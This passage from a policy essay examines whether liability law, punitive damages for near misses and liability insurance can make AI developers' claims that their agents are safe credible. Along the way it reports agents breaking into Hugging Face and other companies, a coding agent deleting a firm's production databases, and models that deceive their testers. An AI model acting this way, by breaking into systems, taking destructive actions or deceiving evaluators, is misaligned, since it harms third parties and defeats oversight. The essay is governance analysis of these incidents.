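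Decisions to withhold a model are harder to score because a model can't misbehave in use if nobody uses it. The company could keep running the model in a secure test environment and let the panel check whether it misbehaved as often as predicted. The coding-agent company could do most of this easily, because it often changes its agent's settings and can sample thousands of merges. Even this test would reveal little about a rare disaster, for which the best available evidence would be the developer's private list of incidents and near misses. California is currently trying to obtain OpenAI's list by subpoena.

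## Whether liability can make self-certification credible

The coding-agent company gains from dropping human review partly because other people bear most of the damage when its agent fails. Courts could change that by making developers pay for all the harm their agents cause. Loosening oversight of an unsafe agent would then lose a developer money, and outsiders could take its certificate more seriously without understanding the technology.

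In the earlier example, 0.5% of unreviewed tasks do $10,000 of damage each. The company and its customer bear only a fifth of that damage, so they clear $2,400 a day by reviewing one task in ten. If they had to pay for all of the damage, reviewing one task in ten would lose them $1,200 a day, so they would keep full review, which clears $1,500 a day.

Full liability would also give the word "ready" a more exact meaning. A review costs $20 and a failure causes $10,000 in damage, so a company that pays for all the damage saves money by skipping reviews only if it expects fewer than one task in 500 to fail. If it pays for only a fifth of the damage, skipping reviews saves money as long as it expects fewer than one in 100 to fail.

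The certificate would still reflect only what the company believes. The German banks' safest-looking borrowers defaulted almost ten times as often as the banks had forecast. A company that misjudged its agent as badly would certify it even though it failed on nearly 2% of tasks. But the company would then pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to test more carefully.

### When liability works

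In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it often costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape being sued. AI developers know more about their risks than regulators do, so the case for liability depends mostly on whether victims can trace the harm, sue the right company and collect damages.

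Tracing harm to its source is hard even for experts, and a patient whose records leak from a clinic has far less information than they do. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Reuters reporting cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Developers have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

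Liability can tolerate some untraced harm. In the example, the external harm comes to $3,600 a day. If victims trace a share t of it to the company and collect, the company keeps the review when

$$3{,}300 - 900 - 3{,}600\,t < 1{,}500$$

which means that t must be more than 25%. If victims collect for only one failure in five, the company drops the review.

Victims who can trace the harm may still not sue. If a failure causes $8,000 of external harm across 400 patients, that is $20 each, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. American class actions let many people sue together, but in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't award damages to people who face only a risk of future harm, as many victims of a data leak do. People are much more likely to sue over deaths. CNA reported that by November, OpenAI faced more than 30 lawsuits over one mass shooting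 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The law must also make the developer pay damages, not only the user. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used the AI" from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. That removes one defense, but it doesn't settle how the developer and its customer should divide the damages.

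Contracts often limit how much of a customer's loss the developer must cover. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have capped their liability to a customer, with some exceptions, at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a customer pays $50,000 a year and an error by the developer's system costs it $2 million, it could recover at most about $50,000 unless an exception applies. People outside the contract, such as a clinic's patients, can still sue the developer, but the contract can require the customer to reimburse the developer for some claims.

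Shifting the cost to customers can do harm because they mostly rely on the developer to tell them how often the agent fails, and many are too small to pay for a large leak. If they knew the failure rate, they would keep the review or pay less for a risky agent.

### A company smaller than the harm

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) argues that companies take too little care and engage in risky activities too often when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

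Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and loosening the controls on its AI system has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. It would go ahead for any gain above $10 billion, although the gain would have to exceed $50 billion to justify the risk to everyone. The company would also have no financial reason to reduce a $5 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

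Victims would probably collect less than a fifth of their damages. They would share the company's assets with lenders and other creditors, and a developer's value rests largely on future sales, which a disaster would destroy. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* quotes Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, as saying he could envision a "firm-busting case" against an AI company. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, liability doesn't make it any more careful.

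Small developers reach that point much sooner. Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.ai, was facing several wrongful-death suits by December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case*. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The filing doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, but people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them.

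A large company can also limit its potential losses by putting a risky activity in a subsidiary. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested how this protection affects pollution, using a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave some American parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other companies. The increase is modest, but it shows that companies respond to limits on their liability.

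The law sometimes caps liability. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited American nuclear operators' liability for an accident to the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues point out that this helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm.

### Careless or merely responsible

Most American injury claims rest on negligence, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that test, the coding-agent company would be negligent, because a review costs $20 and prevents an expected $50 of harm (0.5% of $10,000).

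A developer that skipped the review could not defend itself by showing that every rival skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats did. They also argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force because courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable. If a developer ignores its own safety framework, people harmed by its system may therefore be able to use that as evidence against it.

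But the patients would have to prove the 0.5% failure rate, and the company may never have measured it. Negligence law can even discourage a company from checking its agent's work, because checking creates evidence for people who later sue the company.

Strict liability avoids this problem by making the company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply it to blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro wants to treat advanced AI the same way, making the company that hosts a model and the model's user each liable for the whole harm. Courts would no longer have to decide what counts as careful AI development. Some AI executives have lent support to the comparison by saying that even the best safeguards may not stop AI agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties, as Hawthorne (2026) noted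 in the legal publication Law360.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push developers to compete with their own customers. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't supervise those users or charge them for the risk, so it might stop releasing models. That would be a loss if the models are mostly harmless, but the developer isn't obviously entitled to make strangers bear the risk.

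### The new European rules

The European Union has moved furthest towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness.

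The directive also makes it easier to trace harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. A developer can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update, which matters for agents that change every week. An update can also bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and by June only Hungary had done so.

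The directive would still give the clinic's patients little help. It covers deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. The injuries include medically recognised psychological harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. But the directive's preamble says that an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself, so most patients whose records leaked would have to rely on data protection law. Only individuals can claim, which rules out the coding-agent company's business customers.

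It would also have been little use to Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents that attacked it ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence laws. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers but doesn't provide compensation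 for their victims.

Britain may follow the EU. In October its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### American courts and Congress

American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product, which would expose developers to claims over defective design, or a service, for which victims usually have to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies. That was an early ruling in one case about a chatbot.

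The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. It faces the same January deadline as the other AI bills in Congress.

Courts have little experience with AI agents that act on their own. According to The Indian Express, legal experts told the New York Times that a developer would clearly be responsible if its executives had understood the risks its models posed. They said other claims would be hard to fit under laws built around human intent and knowledge. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside group approves its safety measures. California's lawsuit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so it may not settle much about negligence.

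Developers' views on liability have shifted. In April OpenAI backed a bill that would limit developers' liability, according to t3n's *Neuer Gesetzentwurf* (2026). Stanciuc reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The two positions are compatible if the framework caps those companies' liability.

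### Shields for certified developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirm. The bill was meant to reward developers for passing an outside safety assessment. AI Frontiers reported that it failed this session. The confusion probably arose because legislators had removed the bill's best-known feature, a shield against lawsuits.

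The original version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law that passed sets up a voluntary scheme for approving auditors and treats an audit only as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

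A full shield would have undone the effect of liability. The coding-agent company could drop the review and again clear $2,400 a day instead of $1,500. The certificate would be worth $900 a day per customer, or about $33 million a year for a company with 100 customers, and a company with that much at stake would look hard for a lenient auditor.

The argument for a liability shield is that few developers would volunteer for an audit without one. The shield could be worthwhile if the auditors were strict and developers couldn't choose them. Otherwise, the public would lose the protection that developers' fear of lawsuits provides and get only the opinion of an auditor the developer pays.

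Connecticut offers a much smaller reward. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state will run a trial from October 2027 until March 2031 in which up to five approved organisations can verify AI models. A developer can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but not when the state brings the case. The developer loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a fix the verifier required. The state can also remove a verifier from the trial if a model it verified causes harm that reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

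If such evidence reduced the coding-agent company's expected payments for external harm by a third, the company would still pay for two-thirds of that harm, far more than the 25% needed to make it keep the review. A reward this weak is therefore unlikely to make an unsafe loosening of safeguards profitable by itself, but it may also attract few developers.

### Self-driving cars

Some carmakers have volunteered for the kind of liability that AI developers mostly avoid. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes made a similar promise for Drive Pilot, a system that lets the driver look away from the road.

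Mercedes also set strict limits on when the system would work. In the United States, Drive Pilot drove only on certain motorways, in daylight, in heavy traffic and at up to 40 miles per hour. One would expect roughly such limits from a company that pays for its own mistakes, although regulators imposed some of them. Tesla's system works on far more roads, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching and holds them responsible. Courts don't always agree that the driver alone is responsible. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third to blame for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot, and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

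The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turns the carmakers' promise into a legal duty. For each self-driving model, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds required information. The government had planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

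The coding-agent company could make the same offer by promising to pay for any damage from changes its agent merges without review. The promise would cost $4,500 a day per customer at a failure rate of 0.5%, but $450 at 0.05%. Only the maker of a safe agent could afford it, so customers would learn much more from the offer than from the word "ready". If a company calls its agent ready but refuses to pay for its mistakes, customers have some evidence that it doubts its own claim.

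Liability works better for cars than for AI agents in some ways. A crash is obvious, police and insurers investigate it, and even a terrible one costs far less than a large carmaker is worth. One software fault could cause many crashes, but the company could usually withdraw the system after the first few.

Handing control back to a person is a problem for both self-driving cars and AI agents. If a developer is liable only for what its agent does without approval, it can reduce its liability by making the agent ask for approval just before anything risky. A tired user who clicks "approve" then becomes responsible. British law partly deals with this problem by requiring the car to give the driver enough time to take over. A similar rule for agents would have to depend on whether the user had a realistic chance of spotting the danger.

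### Damages for near misses

Neither strict liability nor a voluntary promise solves the problem of a harm whose damages exceed what the developer can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes addressing this by making developers pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

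Suppose a loosening has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay only $1 trillion. The expected harm that nobody could collect is $4 billion. If the same loosening has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor incident of the same kind, a court could set the punitive damages for the minor incident at

$$\frac{0.001 \times \$4\text{ trillion}}{0.1} = \$40\text{ billion}$$

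The developer would then expect to pay the missing $4 billion on average, and it could afford the award because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Weil seems to have in mind cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but might have done much more with a different target.

A court would struggle to set the award because it would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the judge thought the chance was one in 10,000, the award would fall to $4 billion, and no evidence available today could show which figure was right. Existing American law also limits such awards. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. An incident that did $1 million of damage would therefore usually lead to an award of less than $10 million.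 New legislation might help, but the 2003 limit comes from the Constitution.

Some catastrophes may also come without warning. Weil's proposal would not deter a developer that expected no minor incidents before a disaster.

I think the most serious problem is that a $40 billion penalty would discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by searching its own records, and a company facing Weil's damages would have a strong reason not to search. Aviation has usually taken the opposite approach. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to avoid penalties for many of their own mistakes by reporting them to NASA in confidence. Courts could reduce the damages for incidents that a developer promptly reported, much as the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. But a developer would still pay the least for a near miss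 that nobody ever found.

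## Whether insurance can make self-certification credible

A developer that may have to pay for its agents' near misses has a reason not to look for them. An insurer that covers the damage has the opposite incentive, because it loses money if the agent is worse than the developer claims. It also has to set a premium before anything goes wrong, whereas a court acts afterwards. If an insurer examined an agent and then covered it for a low premium, outsiders would have better evidence that the agent is trustworthy than the developer's word.

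### From application to claim

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. An insurer asked to cover the coding-agent company would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company fills in an application that describes its agent, its past incidents and how much the agent may do without human approval.
2. The insurer inspects the agent or pays specialists to do so. Armilla, which specialises in AI cover, tests models for weaknesses before it commits itself, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).
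3. The insurer quotes a premium or refuses. Armilla turns down anything related to medical diagnosis, for example.
4. The policy lists what the insurer won't pay for (the exclusions), the most it will pay (the limit) and how much of each loss the company must pay itself (the deductible).
5. The company reports major changes to its agent during the year, and the insurer may inspect it again.
6. After a loss, the insurer investigates the claim. It can often refuse to pay if the company lied in its application.

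The deductible is there because people with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem that economists call moral hazard.

The coding-agent company gains $1,800 a day per customer by dropping most of the review. An insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $4,500 a day if 0.5% of unreviewed changes fail, but about $450 if 0.05% do. The company would keep the review at the higher price and drop it at the lower one, and a year of random checks would let the insurer tell which failure rate is correct.

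A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If a clinic's patients can't trace a data leak to the AI agent that caused it, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to charge for that risk. Insurance therefore has most of the same gaps as liability law.

### When a premium changes the decision

Suppose a larger developer's agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and loosening oversight would raise that to 0.3%. The fair premium, which covers the average cost of claims but not the insurer's own costs or profit, would rise from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. If the developer gains $50 million a year by loosening oversight, it will gladly pay the extra $1 million.

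That is the right result if the estimates are accurate and money can make up for the harm. More generally, if the loosening raises the yearly chance of a loss by Δp, the loss is H and the developer's gain is G, a fair premium for full cover prevents the loosening only when

$$\Delta p \times H > G$$

In the example, H would have to exceed $25 billion, or the loosening would have to add more than ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a loss. Otherwise the insurer mainly contributes information. Outsiders could infer from a tripled premium that the insurer thought a loss was three times as likely, but only if somebody published the premium.

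A limit on cover can keep the premium from reflecting the worst harm. Suppose the accident would do $50 billion of damage, but the policy still pays at most $500 million. The loosening now adds $100 million a year of expected harm, while the developer gains $50 million. The fair premium still rises by only $1 million, because the insurer can't lose more than before. If the developer also has $10 billion of its own to lose, its expected costs rise by $21 million, which is less than it gains, so it goes ahead. An outsider who saw only the premium couldn't tell this developer from one whose worst accident would cost $500 million.

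### The proposal to require insurance

In July, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed damages for near misses, argued in AI Frontiers that developers should have to carry liability insurance. He is a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the think tank that republished the essay. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) had raised a similar idea and compared it to compulsory car insurance.

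Weil criticizes schemes like the one in the FRONTIER Act, where developers would hire licensed auditors and could pick lenient ones, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. An insurer could employ the same experts, but it would pay for their mistakes. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, so it wouldn't need to judge AI models. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, and a big change, such as training a more capable model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how risky a system was, which would give developers a financial reason to let them examine it.

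Supporters of licensed auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a respected private certifier whose tests manufacturers pay for. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, whereas AI agents can harm people who never bought them. He thinks a better model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund and which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

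He concedes that premiums won't reflect catastrophes too large for any insurer to pay for. For those, he wants public oversight, a duty on insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and perhaps a rule that makes every developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a disaster. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as monitoring agents more closely, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That seems true of the attack on Hugging Face, but a developer could prevent many small faults without doing anything about a model that deceives its testers.

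Weil expects competition to make premiums accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims, but this seems too optimistic for rare losses. Suppose five honest insurers estimate the yearly chance of a $500 million loss at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%, and the true chance is 0.3%. The developer will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, at a third of the fair price. That insurer loses $1 million a year on average, but it would typically wait centuries for the claim that revealed its mistake, and its managers could collect bonuses on the premiums in the meantime.

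So developers can shop for a lenient insurer much as they can for a lenient auditor, even if no insurer means to be lenient. Publishing all five quotes would help a lot, since their average is correct. Weil's disclosure rule could do this if it covered the quotes developers turned down.

Weil says the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium for a risky practice, but insurers may also be unwilling to sell a developer enough cover at any price. Congress would then have to set the required minimum low enough for insurers to meet, which would leave out the larger harms, or set it higher and in effect ban the developer from operating.

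### Insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made the general case in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Insurers collect detailed records of what goes wrong and use them to set prices. They also have to compete, which is the key to their motivation to reduce risk, according to a summary of the article on the law review site Jotwell.

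Insurers may also take account of harm that their customers ignore. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection of every house, as a post by the Institute for Law & AI points out. By the same logic, an insurer that covered both the coding-agent company and the clinics would have a reason to prevent leaks even if nobody could trace them.

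Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued the opposite in 2022. They accept that insurers try to stop their customers from becoming careless, but think these efforts mostly offset carelessness that insurance itself encourages. In their view, insurers seldom make an activity much safer than it would be without insurance.

There is good evidence that insurance can either reduce or increase harm. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups from a state fund and left station owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, which the state fund had not done. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that when American states made drivers buy insurance, traffic deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell. One reason for the difference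 may be that an insurer can inspect a tank but, at least in those years, could hardly watch how someone drove.

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its record is discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed whether companies had set up safeguards properly. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

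Insurers also learned less from claims than they might have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court. Claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability more than their risk. They can't show how many attacks would have happened without insurance, but their account of why premiums didn't reward better security is persuasive.

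*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a more hopeful lesson. It attributes the failure to insurers having no way to verify what customers told them, and recommends licensed verifiers and a shared database of incidents. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the work. The database has broader support, since Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to collect incident data.

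### Nuclear power's shared cover

The Price-Anderson Act requires American reactor operators to carry liability insurance. As of 2024, each site had $500 million of private cover. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further.

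It is hard to tell whether this made reactors safer, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own institute were inspecting the same plants. But the shared layer of insurance gives operators a reason to care about one another's mistakes.

According to CSIS, a July report by a group of insurers and AI researchers sketched a similar system for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose five developers split a $20 billion pool equally, and the law caps their liability there. In the example of a $50 billion accident, the developer that loosened oversight would expect to pay $9 million more a year ($1 million in premiums and $8 million for its share of the pool), compared with $21 million without the pool and the cap. Its four rivals would together expect to pay another $32 million a year.

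The pool would therefore help the victims but give the developer less reason to be careful, unless the developer's rivals could inspect its systems or charge it more. Reactor operators accept such inspections, but OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to show their systems to a competitor.

### The market in late 2026

General insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

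A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, though, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of exclusions as limited so far. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI losses, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in the autumn that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to avoid insurers that did so.

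Insurance against hacking has moved the other way, and leading insurers now say explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. But a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). These policies also tend to be written for cases where someone breaks in. In April, a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the production databases of the company PocketOS. Nobody had broken in, so such a policy might not have paid. The coding-agent company's customers could easily have the same problem.

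A few specialists sell cover for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, offers up to $50 million of cover. CSIS reports that customers must first meet AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, and that outside evaluators test them every quarter. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, also covers up to $50 million of losses from model errors. The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

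These arrangements are the nearest thing to an insurer that checks systems, prices their risk and refuses cover. However, the company doing the checking doesn't always bear the loss. Armilla, for example, is an agent for insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such agents usually earn a commission while the insurers pay the claims, so Armilla may lose little by being too lenient, unless those insurers withdraw their backing.

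The largest developers mostly bear their own risk. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

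Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses to cover itself. A captive can spread costs over time, but it adds no outside assessment of the risk, because the developer is still risking its own money on its own judgment.

The summer's incidents seem to have sped up a change that was already under way in insurance. The Insurance Services Office was considering exclusions for AI agents by 10 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Afterwards, Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Goes Off-Script* reported that insurers were beginning to treat AI under real human supervision differently from AI that works alone. If insurers charge more to cover AI that works alone, loosening oversight will cost customers money even where the law doesn't require oversight.

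David Sacks has suggested that insurance could also help enforce the White House Accord. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That would give executives a reason to act on warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

### Why the largest risks are hard to price

Insurers have few past losses to learn from. If each of five developers had a 0.1% yearly risk of a $500 million loss, there would be a 95% chance that none of them had one in ten years. If the yearly risk were 0.3%, the chance would still be 86%. Ten years without such a loss would therefore hardly help an insurer tell the two risk levels apart, so the insurer would have to rely on tests and near misses.

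Developers hold most of the evidence an insurer would need to judge their risk. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, written by people who had considered founding an AI insurer, describes the leading developers as poor customers because they mostly don't need outside insurance and know the risks much better than an insurer would. Where insurance is voluntary, the developers most eager to buy it may be those that privately expect trouble. Compulsory cover would bring in the safer developers too, but insurers would still have to work out which ones were safer.

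A widely used model can also fail for all its users at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of a loss in any year. Claims average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will face more than $50 million of claims in a year only about once in 1,700 years. If all the companies use the same model and incur losses together, it will face $10 billion of claims once in 1,000 years. Average annual claims are the same in both cases, but an insurer with $50 million to pay claims would go bankrupt in the shared loss after paying 0.5% of what it owed.

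That insurer would also have little reason to charge enough for the risk of the shared failure, since it can't lose more than it has. An Aon executive has said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from a single AI provider's mistake. Some insurers have responded by excluding such events, which keeps them solvent but leaves victims without cover.

### What would show that it works

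Insurance could make self-certification credible only if premiums predicted harm. One way to test this would be to rank insured AI agents by the premium charged per dollar of cover, then re-check a random sample of each agent's work. If the fifth that were most expensive to insure failed no more often than the cheapest fifth, insurers' approval would be weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy.

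Showing that insurance makes agents safer would be harder. An insurer could randomly offer half its customers a discount for keeping human review, and have outsiders check 10,000 merged changes from each half. Finding 30 serious faults in the half offered the discount and 50 in the other would be fairly good evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The outsiders should count faults rather than claims, because an insurer can reduce its claims with exclusions and good lawyers without making the clinic's patients any safer.

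For the large developers, the most convincing evidence that insurance can make self-certification credible would be a case where an insurer's refusal of coverage led a developer to delay a model or restore human review. No such case is publicly known.
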